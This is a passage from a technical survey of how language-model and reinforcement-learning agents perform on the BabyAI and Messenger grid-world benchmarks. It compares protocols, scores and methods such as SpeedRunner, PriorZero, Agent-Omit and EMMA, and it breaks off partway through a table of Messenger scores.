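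All five scores that changed went up, by 8 to 38 points, so the second runs probably also corrected something in the set-up, such as the way the software served the models or formatted their prompts. The difference affects the conclusion about images. According to the documentation, adding the image lowered Llama 3.2 90B's score by 27 points, or 4.5 standard errors. According to the paper, it lowered the score by 6 points, which could be chance.

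### The leaderboard and current models

The public leaderboard that Paglieri and colleagues maintain ranks models by "% Progress", their average over all six games. This average can't be converted into a BabyAI score, because a newer model could have a higher average through gains in any of the games. The games count equally, so BabyAI contributes at most 16.7 points. In 2024, it supplied about 40% of GPT-4o's 32.3 points, because GPT-4o did much worse on the other games. If GPT-4o had completed every BabyAI mission, its overall score would have risen only to 36.1%.

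For newer models, BabyAI results come from researchers who used BALROG's tasks in their own experiments. These experiments change the prompt, the history or the step limit, so their scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2024 table.

### Four saturated tasks and one that was left

By 2026, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, had saturated four of the five tasks, meaning it scored too near the maximum for them to separate it from stronger models. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster, Stronger*, wanted to measure how much agents gain by learning from experience, so they needed tasks with room for improvement. Only `pick_up_seq_go_to` had any. GPT-5.4-mini completed about 67% of its missions without learning anything beforehand. If it completed nearly all missions of the other four types, it averaged about 93% over the five tasks, compared with 77.6% for GPT-4o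 in 2024.

The four saturated tasks include `putnext`, which requires placing one object beside another. In 2024, Paglieri and colleagues identified this as a particular weakness of the models they tested.

In the baseline, the model ran with reasoning set to low and used ReAct, a common method in which it writes a short thought before each action. Unlike in BALROG's standard protocol, the prompt included the full history of the episode, and the model could make at most 30 calls per episode.

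The remaining task is probably harder because "after you" puts the second step first in the instruction. An agent that follows the order of the words may treat the task as finished, since the text does not indicate that its early visit to the second target did not count.

### Letting the model write its own programs

Huang and colleagues' system, SpeedRunner, lets an agent build up a library of small programs as it plays. It alternates between two phases:

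1. The acting model plays ten missions. It can use the six primitive actions and any program in the library, and the system records everything that happens, including the moves a program makes.
2. A second copy of the model, working as a programmer, studies the recordings and then adds, changes or deletes programs.

The programmer writes code to search the recordings, for example to count how often a program failed, instead of reading them from start to finish. Huang and colleagues don't let it replay a mission to see whether a new program would have solved it, because an agent in the real world usually can't undo what it did.

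In BabyAI, the programmer ran its draft code for interpreting instructions on the recorded instructions and found that "after you" reverses the order of the tasks. A version of SpeedRunner whose programmer could read the recordings but not run code on them missed this, which led to failures in 6.7% of episodes. The libraries also contained programs such as `solve_sequential_mission`, which handles a whole mission. At the end of training, a library held about six functions on average.

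After 200 training missions, the agent completed nearly all of the 30 test missions and used about an eighth as many output tokens as the ReAct baseline. None of the other methods came close to a perfect score, including one that saved written advice in the prompt and another that saved programs but never revised them.

The gain is too large to be chance. If the true success rate were 67%, the standard error over 30 missions would be 8.6 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues repeated the training three times. But with 30 test missions, an agent that fails one mission in ten would still complete them all about 4% of the time.

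The limit of 30 calls may account for part of the gain. The baseline uses one call per move, so it has at most 30 moves, while a single call to a program can make a dozen. The scripted bot needs about 12 moves for this type of mission, so the baseline has some room for mistakes, but not a lot. Huang and colleagues chose the limit because further calls no longer meaningfully improved the success rate, so the limit's effect is probably small.

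An eighth of the output tokens does not mean an eighth of the cost. Huang and colleagues calculate the price of an episode as

$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{in}} N_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{cache}} N_{\text{cache}} + p_{\text{out}} N_{\text{out}},$$

where the $N$s are the numbers of new input tokens, repeated input tokens that the provider has stored, and output tokens, and the $p$s are their prices. For GPT-5.4-mini, these were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50 per million tokens in May 2026. The total includes the programmer's work, spread over the missions it learned from. Output is the most expensive kind of token, so saving it matters most, but the programmer's share shrinks only if the agent goes on to play many missions with the finished library.

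The high score also measures something different from the baseline's 67%, which shows how reliably a model can control an agent move by move. With SpeedRunner, the model mostly decides which program to call, and the program moves the agent. In effect, GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own version of the scripted bot that BabyAI's developers programmed by hand in 2018. This impressive result shows that the model can learn to program a solution from recorded games, but it doesn't show that the model became better at following the text from one step to the next.

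Programs did not help every model equally. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 27B, both models used fewer output tokens with SpeedRunner, but Gemini 3 Flash ended with a significantly higher success rate with written advice. It had also started from a higher score than GPT-5.4-mini. Huang and colleagues suspect that a capable model loses some flexibility when it hands too many decisions to fixed code. They couldn't afford to test the largest models, which presumably would have had even less room to improve on these tasks.

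### Giving the model a map

Kumar and colleagues worked on a different problem, remembering what the agent has seen and reasoning about what it hasn't. They built a program, which they call a belief-based world model, that keeps track of this during the episode and that the language model can query. A belief here is a set of probabilities for where something might be. Most world models for language-model agents instead predict the results of an agent's actions.

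For BabyAI, the program builds a map from the text observations. It sets the agent's starting cell to $(0,0)$ and updates the agent's position and direction after every command. If the text stays the same after "go forward", the program treats the move as blocked and keeps the agent's position unchanged. BabyAI-Text never reports failed moves, so language models would otherwise have to infer them.

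At first, the program does not know where in the room the agent is standing. It can work this out once it has read about a wall ahead and a wall to one side, because it knows that the room has 6 by 6 cells of floor. From then on, every cell $c$ that could still contain the unseen target has the probability

$$b(c) = \frac{1}{|C|},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of such cells. Suppose the agent starts with a wall 3 steps ahead and another 3 steps to its left. Two cells of floor lie ahead of it and three behind, two to its left and three to its right. The program rules out the starting cell and every cell within two steps of it, 13 cells in all, which leaves 23 of the 36 with a probability of 4.3% each. Whenever a cell turns out to be empty or to contain something else, the program removes it and the other cells share its probability. When only 12 remain, each has about 8%. As soon as the target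 comes into view, its cell gets 100%.

The model can query an object's location, the contents of a given position, or the whole map without using up a step.

The program's belief is not perfect. In Kumar and colleagues' own sample observation, a red ball lies one step in front of the starting position, so the rule about cells within two steps can't hold for every object. The program also misses some empty cells. The text leaves out empty cells, so any cell in view that it does not mention must be empty, but the program only counts a cell as empty if it lies between the agent and a wall mentioned in the text, or if the agent has stepped on it.

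Kumar and colleagues tested three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6) on the four tasks other than `open`, with a limit of 64 moves. They also gave some agents a checker called WALL-E, which rejects impossible moves before the agent makes them and explains why. Using the belief and the checker together improved every agent on all three benchmarks in the study, BabyAI, the household game ALFWorld and the science game ScienceWorld.

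Sonnet 4.6 was already close to the maximum score in those two games but not in BabyAI. The checker made little difference to its BabyAI results, probably because the model seldom tried impossible moves. Access to the belief substantially improved both its success and its speed. In BabyAI, it seems to have had much more trouble knowing where things were than knowing which moves the game allows. But Kumar and colleagues ran Sonnet only once, while the results for the other two models are averages over three runs.

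Sonnet 4.6 had not saturated these tasks, although the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had saturated all but one. The results are compatible if most of Sonnet's failures were in `pick_up_seq_go_to`, which makes up a quarter of Kumar and colleagues' tasks. They also measured success as a function of the number of steps taken, so an agent that completes every mission slowly can still improve. The prompts differed too, because Kumar and colleagues corrected BALROG's explanation of "pick up" to refer to the object in front of the agent instead of the one below it.

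Questions don't count as steps, so the results also leave out the extra model replies and tokens an agent uses when it asks about the map before each move.

Some of the improvement may come from information that the other agents lacked. The prompt for the belief-based agent mentions the 6 by 6 room, and the program applies rules about where objects can be. Kumar and colleagues found that a belief worked consistently better than a simple record of what the agent had seen, but they tested this with Llama and Qwen on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, not on BabyAI. In a BabyAI room with only 36 cells, an accurate map of what the agent has seen might be most of what a model needs.

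## BabyAI in agent-training suites

BALROG keeps BabyAI's step-by-step moves, but researchers who train language models as agents mostly use a version in which a single command, such as "go to red ball 1", makes the software move the agent to the object. Three suites, each a collection of environments with a common interface, included this version between 2024 and 2025, and its rules changed over that period.

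### What each suite changed

*AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first of the three, included BabyAI among nine tasks for testing language models and replaced its numerical observations and actions with text. The wording differs from that of BabyAI-Text. Every object has a number, so the agent can tell "red ball 1" from "red ball 2". The text also gives the distance to the wall ahead. If the agent walks into something, the software reports a barrier, whereas BabyAI-Text repeats the old observation.

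Ma and colleagues also added a finer score. They divided each mission into subgoals by hand and defined the progress rate after $t$ steps as

$$r_t = \max_{0 \le i \le t} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(s_i, g_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of subgoals and $f(s_i, g_k)$ is 1 if the state at step $i$ matches subgoal $g_k$ and 0 if not. An agent that gets two thirds of the way through a mission and then fails has a progress rate of 0.67 and a success of 0.

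*AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) runs 14 environments as web services, so that one training program can use all of them in the same format. BabyAI supplies 40 of the suite's 89 task types and has 900 missions, of which 90 are for testing. For the other 810, the suite includes recorded solutions to imitate, which come from human annotators and models such as GPT-4-Turbo and average 5.7 rounds.

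*AgentGym-RL* (2025) then shifted the emphasis from imitation to reinforcement learning, with a framework that trains language models over many turns without a stage of imitation first. Later papers cite it for the usual BabyAI protocol of 18 levels with 810 training and 90 test missions, but AgentGym already had the 810 and 90. The 18 levels may also date from AgentGym, because 900 missions divide evenly among 18 levels (50 each) but not among 40.

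It is less clear which suite introduced the high-level commands. Ma and colleagues mention only a textual action space, but numbering the objects has little use unless a command can refer to them, so AgentBoard probably had them already. The prompt that Ning, Fang and colleagues (2026) print in *Agent-Omit* lists the following commands for the AgentGym version:

| Command | What the software does |
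|---|---|
| turn left, turn right, move forward | makes one primitive move |
| go to red ball 1 | walks to the object |
| pick up blue key 1 | walks to the object and picks it up |
| go through green open door 1 | walks through an open door |
| toggle and go through green closed door 1 | walks to the door, opens it and goes through |
| toggle | opens the door directly ahead |

The server finds a path with a breadth-first search, which spreads outwards from the agent cell by cell until it reaches the target. According to *PriorZero* (Xiong, Pu and colleagues, 2026), the server repeats this search at every step and offers between 3 and 15 commands, all of which the agent can carry out.

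### Fourteen decisions or three

Suppose the instruction is "go to the red ball". The agent stands at (1,1), written as (column, row), and faces east. A yellow key lies at (4,1). The room's east wall has a locked yellow door at (7,3), and the ball is behind it at (10,3).

| High-level command | Primitive actions it replaces | Number |
|---|---|---|
| pick up yellow key 1 | forward twice, pick up | 3 |
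| toggle and go through yellow locked door 1 | forward three times, turn right, forward twice, turn left, toggle, forward twice | 10 |
| go to red ball 1 | forward | 1 |

A mission that takes 14 decisions with primitive actions might take three with high-level commands. If a model makes each decision correctly 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the episode, it succeeds in 49% of such missions with primitive actions and 86% with high-level commands. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so the gap would be smaller in practice, but scores from the two versions are still not comparable.

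The model still has to recognise that the door is locked, choose the yellow key over keys of other colours, and fetch it before trying the door. It no longer has to work out that "1 step forward" means it should stop walking, which both Flan-T5 and Jev struggled to do. Ning and colleagues' prompt also includes the rule that a locked door needs a key of its own colour, so the model does not have to discover it.

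The model must still explore, because the command "go to red ball 1" does not help until the ball has come into view. In a large room or a maze, the model must turn, walk and go through doors to find it.

Guessing also takes fewer steps in the high-level version. Visiting all eight objects in a room takes about 40 primitive moves, but only eight high-level commands if the objects are in view, which fits within even a ten-turn limit.

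### Eighteen levels without PutNext

Xiong and colleagues list the 18 levels in four groups:

| Group | Levels | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 11 | GoToRedBall, GoToObjMazeS7, GoToImpUnlock |
| Pickup | 3 | PickupLoc, PickupAbove |
| Interaction | 2 | ActionObjDoor, FindObjS7 |
| Compositional | 2 | OneRoomS20, SynthLoc |

Navigation makes up 61% of an average over these 18 levels. None of them is from PutNext, the family that requires placing one object beside another and the hardest of the basic families for the agents of 2018. Neither Ning and colleagues nor Xiong and colleagues list a command for dropping things. An agent can therefore do very well on this version without ever placing one object beside another.

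The reward is BabyAI's usual one. Xiong and colleagues give a limit of 20 steps, under which the highest possible reward, for a mission completed in one command, would be 0.955. But they report an average of 0.995 on FindObjS7, so the server probably measures time against a longer limit, perhaps BabyAI's original one in primitive moves. Readers therefore can't convert the average rewards into numbers of decisions.

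### Adding a language model to a planner

Xiong and colleagues studied whether a language model's general knowledge helps an agent that plans ahead. They started with UniZero, an agent whose world model is a network that learns from play to predict the results of actions. Before each move, UniZero searches through imagined sequences of actions and chooses the most promising one. Its only initial knowledge of English comes from a small pretrained text encoder.

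PriorZero adds the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model writes a short analysis of the situation, and the software then measures how probable it finds each available command, much as GLAM does. These probabilities influence only the first step of the search:

$$P_{\text{root}}(a) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{WM}}(a) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a),$$

where $\pi_{\text{WM}}$ is the world model's own preference for command $a$, $\pi_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model's, and $\alpha = 0.5$. Later steps of the search take place in imagined states that have no text description, so the language model has nothing to read there. Training alternates between the two parts, with 500 updates of the world model followed by 100 of the language model, which learns from the world model's estimates of how good each move was.

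PriorZero and UniZero each trained on all 18 levels at once for about 100,000 steps. PriorZero's average reward levelled off at 0.82 and UniZero's at 0.79. The largest difference was on SynthLoc, which mixes several kinds of instruction and adds location phrases. PriorZero averaged 0.96 there, while UniZero stayed at 0.

These figures don't fit together well. SynthLoc alone should add 0.96/18, or about 0.053, to PriorZero's lead in the average, but the overall lead is only 0.03. UniZero would therefore have to be ahead on the other levels taken together. Xiong and colleagues, however, report that UniZero led only on FindObjS7, by 0.035, and that PriorZero gained 5 to 13 points on four other levels. The overall average comes from three training runs and the single-level results from two, which may explain part of the mismatch.

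Xiong and colleagues attribute the SynthLoc result to location phrases, which the language model already understands and UniZero never learned by trial and error. But UniZero did learn PickupLoc, which also uses location phrases, and PriorZero's advantage there was small. UniZero more likely struggled with the combination of location phrases and several kinds of task. The average of 0.96 is also puzzling. It leaves room for hardly any failures, but the original SynthLoc includes "put next to" instructions, which an agent that cannot drop objects would fail. The test missions may have been few, or easier than those in the original level.

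Without the planning search, the same trained language model scored almost zero on five levels, including OneRoomS20 and GoToObjMazeS7, where the full system scored at least 0.90. In these two levels, the target is often out of sight at the start. The model alone still scored at least 0.87 on easy levels such as GoToDoor.

Every agent stayed near 0 on GoToImpUnlock, where the instructions don't mention the locked doors. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the level needs longer training or intermediate rewards. The 20-command limit may also be too short to search nine rooms and then go back for a key. The small 2020 network did far better with primitive moves, but it learned from a million demonstrations.

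### Training an agent to forget

A language-model agent rereads its whole history at every turn, including old observations and its own earlier reasoning. In the Agent-Omit study, Ning and colleagues trained agents to leave some of this out to reduce computation. At any turn, the agent may skip its written reasoning or add a tag that deletes the observation from a particular earlier turn.

Training had two stages. The researchers first removed thoughts and observations from recorded episodes one at a time, and kept the cuts that saved tokens without spoiling the result. The model learned to imitate these, with 2,758 examples for BabyAI. It then practised on the 810 training missions by reinforcement learning, with the reward

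$$0.8\,R_{\text{task}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{omit}},$$

where $R_{\text{omit}}$ is the share of tokens saved. It is 0 whenever the agent fails the task, so saving tokens on a failed mission earns nothing.

On the 90 test missions, with at most 10 turns each, the scores were as follows. The models other than Qwen3-8B date from 2025 and had no training on the task:

| Agent | Score | Tokens per mission |
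|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 60.81 | 19,162 |
| Qwen3-8B after the imitation stage | 72.25 | 12,265 |
| Qwen3-8B after both stages | 84.36 | 6,643 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.74 | 9,578 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, answering without long reasoning | 80.20 | 1,166 |
| OpenAI o3 | 78.54 | |

The trained model did much better than the untrained one while using about a third of the tokens. Its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is too small to be strong evidence that it is better, since with 90 missions the standard error of the difference is up to 5.6 points.

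The scores that Ning and colleagues label as accuracy are probably average rewards. They can't be plain success rates, because a success rate over 90 missions must be a multiple of 1/90, and the closest multiples to 84.36% are 83.33% and 84.44%. If the scores are average rewards, the true success rates would be somewhat higher.

The table also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from forgetting. The final model had practised on 810 BabyAI missions, and that practice alone might have produced much of its gain in score over the untrained model. The omission reward, though, presumably accounts for much of the saving in tokens. The researchers separated the effects of their method's parts only on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

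A BabyAI agent can discard old observations with little loss, because the relative positions in them go out of date as soon as it moves. But it needs to remember which rooms it has searched and where it saw a key.

### Repeated actions and borrowed memories

Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. They start with a row of blanks and fill in many words in parallel, which makes them fast. In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether they also make good agents. They used AgentBoard's 112 BabyAI missions, with up to 30 steps each, and repeated each run three times:

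| Model | Type | Success rate | Progress rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | ordinary | 36.6% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | ordinary | 32.1% | 45.7% |
| Llada-8B | diffusion | 16.1% | 22.0% |
| Dream-7B | diffusion | 8.9% | 14.8% |
| DVar-8B | diffusion | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| FdLLM-7B | diffusion | 5.4% | 12.6% |

DVar-8B and FdLLM-7B differ slightly in progress rate but not in success rate. The weakest ordinary model succeeded twice as often as the best diffusion model, a gap of almost three standard errors.

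Lu and colleagues also counted "retry loops", in which an agent repeats the same action at least three times in a row. Across BabyAI and two other text worlds, the diffusion models had them far more often. In one example from the household game ALFWorld, an agent goes to the same cabinet three times, although the game replies that nothing happens. The BabyAI equivalent is repeatedly walking into the same obstacle, as Jev did, although AgentBoard's text at least mentions the barrier. In a BabyAI episode printed in the paper, the ordinary Qwen3-8B walks into a barrier twice and turns away each time.

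Their explanation is that a diffusion model works on its whole answer at once, which weakens the influence of the latest observation. This is plausible, but the models were also trained differently, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

Lu and colleagues also tried having a second model summarise the history every five steps. In ALFWorld, this raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 36.6% to between 54.5% and 67.2%, depending on the summariser. In BabyAI, the rate fell from 28.6% to between 20.5% and 24.1%. They attribute the drop to BabyAI's long observations. Outdated positions could also be a cause, since a summary that mentions a key "3 steps ahead" misleads an agent that has since turned round.

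*Learning How to Remember* tests a more ambitious kind of memory. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to turn past episodes into reusable notes, and then checked whether notes from ALFWorld help in BabyAI. They did not use the suites' version of the game. Their own translator numbers the cells of the 7 by 7 view and places the agent at (3,6), the middle of the bottom row. For an object at $(x, y)$, it computes

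$$d_{\text{forward}} = 6 - y, \qquad d_{\text{sideways}} = x - 3,$$

and a negative sideways value means left. A red ball at (2,3) becomes "3 steps forward and 1 step to the left". The translator leaves out walls, and the agent uses primitive moves.

The agent completed 16.67% of missions without notes, 13.54% with detailed notes and 17.71% with more abstract ones. Liang and colleagues conclude that abstract knowledge transfers better between worlds. However, all three figures are multiples of 1/96, which suggests that the agent completed 16, 13 and 17 of 96 missions. One extra success is no evidence that the abstract notes helped, and the three fewer with detailed notes could easily be chance.

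### One model, several BabyAI scores

Qwen3-8B appears in most of these studies, with very different results. It scored 60.81 in the test by Ning and colleagues and 32.1% in the one by Lu and colleagues. It was probably also the model that scored 16.67% for Liang and colleagues, since their other transfer experiments used it. None of these numbers is wrong, but each describes a different test, and a reader who compares BabyAI scores from two papers needs to check five things:

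- **Action set.** Primitive moves test whether the model can steer. High-level commands test whether it chooses the right targets in the right order. It also matters whether the prompt lists the commands that are possible at each step, as in PriorZero, because the model then only has to pick one.
- **Observation.** The text may include walls and failed moves, as in AgentBoard, or leave them out. An agent that gets no information about walls can only discover them by bumping into them.
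- **Turn limit.** Ning and colleagues allow 10 turns, Xiong and colleagues 20, and Lu and colleagues 30. A turn can be one step or a walk across the room, so 10 high-level turns may allow more movement than 30 primitive ones.
- **Levels.** A paper may use 18 levels, all 40 on AgentGym's server, or BALROG's five one-room tasks. The server chooses a mission from a single number $d$, with level $(d \bmod 40) + 1$ and random seed $\lfloor d/40 \rfloor$. Someone who simply counts upwards from 0 will therefore test all 40 levels, including many that the 18-level protocol leaves out.
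- **Reward.** Suppose an agent fetches the key and opens the door from the example above, but runs out of turns before it reaches the ball. With three equal subgoals, its progress rate is 0.67, while its success and its graded reward are both 0. If it reaches the ball halfway through the time limit, its success and progress rate are both 1, and its graded reward is 0.55.

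## Messenger and learning to read a game manual

In BabyAI, the instruction changes from mission to mission, while keys, doors and balls always behave the same way. Messenger keeps the goal fixed but changes the figures' roles and movements from game to game. Hanjie and colleagues built it in 2021 to test whether an agent can learn to connect the words of a manual to figures on a grid with only the reward to link the two.

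The scores in this section are historical. They come from small networks trained on the game itself. Any prior knowledge of English these networks had came from a pretrained text encoder.

### The rules

The game takes place on a 10 by 10 grid, and the agent sees all of it from above, so it never has to search for anything. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay in place. It interacts with another figure by being in the same cell, and there is no command for picking things up.

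The other figures come from a set of 12 entities, such as an airplane, a mage and a dog. In each game, every entity on the grid has one of three roles (message, goal or enemy) and one of three movement types (chasing the agent, fleeing from it or standing still). The rewards depend only on the roles:

| Event | Reward | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the message | +0.5 | The message disappears and the game continues |
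| It reaches the goal with the message | +1 | The agent wins |
| It reaches the goal without the message | −1 | The agent loses |
| It touches an enemy | −1 | The agent loses |

A perfect game earns 1.5. An agent that fetches the message but then runs into an enemy scores −0.5, and its win rate is the same as if it had never found the message.

Nguyen and Lee (2025) note in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* that the agent's symbol changes when it picks up the message. The agent can therefore see at every step which half of the task it is on, unlike in BabyAI's sequences of "go to" clauses.

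Nguyen and Lee also found two places where the software departs from the published rules. An agent gets −2 in the rare case that it collides with two enemies at once, and an agent can sometimes collide with a figure that is not in its cell.

The software has no built-in step limit. Ecosyste.ms' *Messenger-EMMA* (2021), a copy of the project's documentation, recommends adding one because some games might otherwise never end. It also mentions that the developers gave a reward of −1 for running out of time in training. Hanjie and colleagues allowed 4, 64 and 128 steps in the game's three stages. Nguyen and Lee allowed only 32 in the second and third, so their win rates are not strictly comparable with the original ones.

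### The manual

A manual has one sentence for each entity. Hanjie and colleagues collected the sentences from crowd workers instead of generating them from templates. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are 5,316 sentences, and that an airplane may appear as a "plane", a "jet" or an "airliner". Twelve entities, three roles and three movements make 108 combinations, so each has at most about 49 sentences on average. With 49 sentences for each of its three entities, a single game could have about 118,000 different manuals.

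A typical manual is 30 to 60 words long, and the collection uses a vocabulary of 1,125 words. The language is far more varied than BabyAI's artificial language, although the sentences only give a name, a role and usually a movement.

The crowd workers' English is sometimes odd. One sentence refers to "the mage who possesses the enemy that is deadly", which presumably means that the mage is the enemy. According to the project's documentation, some sentences contain no useful information, though the agent can usually work out what to do from the others. *SmartPlay* (2023), which tests language models on Messenger, adds a line of advice to the manual because even people find the original hard to follow.

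### Three stages

Hanjie and colleagues divided the game into stages of increasing difficulty.

In stage 1, the agent starts in the middle of the grid, two steps from each of three stationary entities. The sentences give only the entities' names and roles. By default, the agent starts with the message in 20% of games and must go to the goal. In the other games, it must go to the message. The first correct contact wins, so an agent that walked to one of the three entities at random would win a third of its games.

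In stage 2, the entities move, and the agent always starts without the message, so it must complete both halves of the task. There is still one entity for each role. In the training games, one entity always chases, one flees and one stands still. The test games include other mixtures, such as two chasers and one that flees. A June 2021 update added the wider set of test mixtures and all of stage 3, so older copies of the software have an easier test.

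Stage 3 has five entities and a six-sentence manual. Besides the message, the goal and the enemy, there are two extra enemies, one that looks exactly like the message and one that looks exactly like the goal. The sixth sentence describes an entity that is not on the grid. It has the same name as the original enemy but moves differently, and according to the manual it is a message or a goal.

### One game, sentence by sentence

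Nguyen and Lee print an example of a stage 3 game. The grid contains one ship, two identical planes and two identical researchers. The agent gets these six sentences, shortened here:

| Sentence | Figure it describes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| The boat is going away and is a goal | none | none |
| The ferry is approaching and is an adversary | the ship | enemy |
| The plane is fleeing and has the classified report | one of the planes | message |
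| The airplane is chasing you and is an enemy | the other plane | enemy |
| The researcher "won't budge" and is a vital goal | one of the researchers | goal |
| The researcher is coming closer and is an enemy | the other researcher | enemy |

The boat and the ferry are the same kind of entity, and so are the plane and the airplane. The agent can therefore tell from the names alone that one plane has the message and the other will end the game, but not which is which.

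Suppose the agent is at (5,5), written as (column, row), and the planes are at (5,2) and (8,5), both three cells away. The agent stays still for a step while one plane moves to (5,1) and the other to (7,5). The first is now four cells away and the second two, so the plane in column 5 is fleeing and has the message. If the agent had also moved, its own movement would have changed the distances, so it would have had to compare each plane's old and new positions instead.

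The agent can identify the other entities from the same step. One researcher has not moved, so it is the goal. The ship has come closer, so the sentence about the ferry applies to it, and the sentence about the boat going away describes nothing on the grid. The agent now has to catch the fleeing plane and reach the motionless researcher while the ship, another plane and the other researcher chase it.

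An agent that knew every name but ignored movement would have to guess between the two planes and then between the two researchers. Even if it dodged every enemy it recognised, it would win about a quarter of such games.

### From symbol to word

Unlike in the example, the agent doesn't know at the start which symbol is the plane. The grid contains arbitrary symbols, so the plane might be the number 2, and nothing in the observation connects that number to the word "plane", "jet" or "airliner".

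In principle, the rewards contain enough information to work out which symbol stands for which name. Suppose a stage 2 game shows the symbols 2, 5 and 7, and in the manual the plane is the message, the dog is the goal and the mage is the enemy. There are six ways to pair the three symbols with the three names. If the agent touches symbol 2 and gets 0.5, then touches symbol 5 and gets 1, only one pairing is left, so a perfect reasoner would need to win only one game.

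A neural network learns much more slowly, because the reward shows only whether the game went well, not why. From the same few rewards, the network has to learn that it should read the sentences, that names and roles matter, and how to move.

An agent could also learn the names without playing, by counting which words and symbols appear together. If symbol 2 appears with the words "plane", "dog" and "mage" in one game and with "plane", "queen" and "ship" in another, and no other symbol appears in both, then symbol 2 must be the plane. Hanjie and colleagues call the games that allow this "multi-combination" games, because each entity appears with different entities from game to game.

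Messenger includes "single-combination" games, in which the same entities always appear together, to test whether an agent can learn the names from the rewards. If three symbols and three names only ever occur as a group, each symbol occurs with each name equally often, so counting can't show which name belongs to which symbol. The agent has to touch things and see what happens. There are only a few such games, so the software picks one of them a quarter of the time in training so that the agent practises on them.

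### Roles that never repeat

There are 1,320 ways to give the three roles to three of the twelve entities. Hanjie and colleagues use 44 of these for training, 32 for validation and 32 for testing.

The split between training and test games is deliberately difficult. Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) explain in *SILG*, a collection of five language games that includes Messenger, that no entity has the same role in both. If the dog carries the message in any training game, it never does so in a test game.

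In Messenger, an agent that relies on habits such as "go to the dog" does worse than chance in testing, whereas an ordinary random split would have let it benefit from them. Zhong and colleagues designed one network to play all five games in their collection and trained it on stage 1 of Messenger. It won 0% of its test games, compared with about 33% for blind guessing. The best variant, which added a pretrained language model and the kind of attention described below, won 31%, and people won all of their games.

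To score well on the test, the agent must therefore learn the roles from the manual. All twelve symbols appear in training, so it does not have to handle new entities.

### EMMA

Hanjie and colleagues designed a network for this problem called EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention). For each figure on the grid, EMMA finds the sentence that describes that figure and replaces the figure's symbol with the sentence's content.

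In this lookup, each sentence gets a label, called a key, and content, called a value. Each symbol gets a search term, called a query. All three are lists of numbers that the network learns.

A pretrained language model, BERT, first turns the words of a sentence into vectors $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The key is a weighted average of these vectors after a learned transformation $W_k$:

$$k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i W_k t_i, \qquad \alpha = \text{softmax}(u_k \cdot t_1, \dots, u_k \cdot t_n).$$

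The learned vector $u_k$ determines which words count most, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The value $v$ comes from the same formula with its own $W_v$ and $u_v$. The separate parameters let the key draw mainly on the words for the name and the value on the words for the role and movement.

The network then compares the query $q_e$ of entity $e$ with the key $k_j$ of each of the $m$ sentences and averages the values accordingly:

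$$x_e = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \gamma_j v_j, \qquad \gamma_j = \frac{\exp(q_e \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} \exp(q_e \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Suppose the query for symbol 2 scores 4 against the sentence about the plane, 1 against the sentence about the dog and 0 against the one about the mage. The weights are then 94%, 5% and 2%, and $x_e$ is almost exactly the value of the plane's sentence.

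EMMA puts $x_e$ in the cell where the plane was. It does this for every entity, adds a vector for the agent, and passes the resulting grid to a small network that picks one of the five actions. It combines the grids from the last three steps to show movement.

The part of the agent that picks the action does not receive the original symbols. If the plane has the message in one game and the dog has it in the next, their cells contain similar vectors, so what the agent has learned about reaching a message carries over. An agent that received the symbols could learn that symbol 5 is usually good, which would hurt its performance in the test games.

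Every step of this calculation changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so reinforcement learning can adjust the queries and keys along with the rest of the network. If the agent treated symbol 2 as the plane and won, the update strengthens that link. Hanjie and colleagues report that the trained network gave most of each symbol's weight to the right sentence, although its training never supplied the correct matches.

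They trained EMMA in stages, starting stage 2 from the network that had learned stage 1. This seems to have helped a great deal on the test games. When Peng, Hu and colleagues trained EMMA on stage 2 from scratch in *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (2023), it won 96% of its training games, as many as with staged training, but only 45% of its test games, compared with 85% with staged training. In stage 1 nothing moves and every sentence gives only a name and a role, so there is little to learn except which symbol belongs to which name.

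### The scores of 2021

Hanjie and colleagues compared EMMA with several other networks. The clearest evidence comes from stage 2, for which they report win rates on both training and test games:

| Agent | How it uses the manual | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-ID | gets a code for the game in place of the text | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Mean bag of sentences | averages all the sentences into one vector | 2.1% | 4.7% |
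| Bayesian attention | matches sentences to symbols by counting words | 69% | 41% |
| txt2π | mixes text and grid in several layers | 94% | 0.3% |
| EMMA | looks up a sentence for each symbol | 95% | 85% |

The two agents at the top hardly learned to play. txt2π, a network from earlier research on game manuals, learned the training games nearly as well as EMMA but won only 3 in 1,000 test games. Those two agents won more, so txt2π must have picked up habits that led it to the wrong figures.

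Peng and colleagues offer further evidence that such habits are the main problem. Their network also replaces each symbol with a vector that depends on the manual, but the training penalises the network when the symbol can be guessed from that vector. On stage 2 it won 76% of the test games, while EMMA won 45% under the same training from scratch, although both had won nearly all the training games.

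This table gives the test scores for all three stages:

| Player | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert humans | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| Network with the true mapping | 97% | 87% | 80% |
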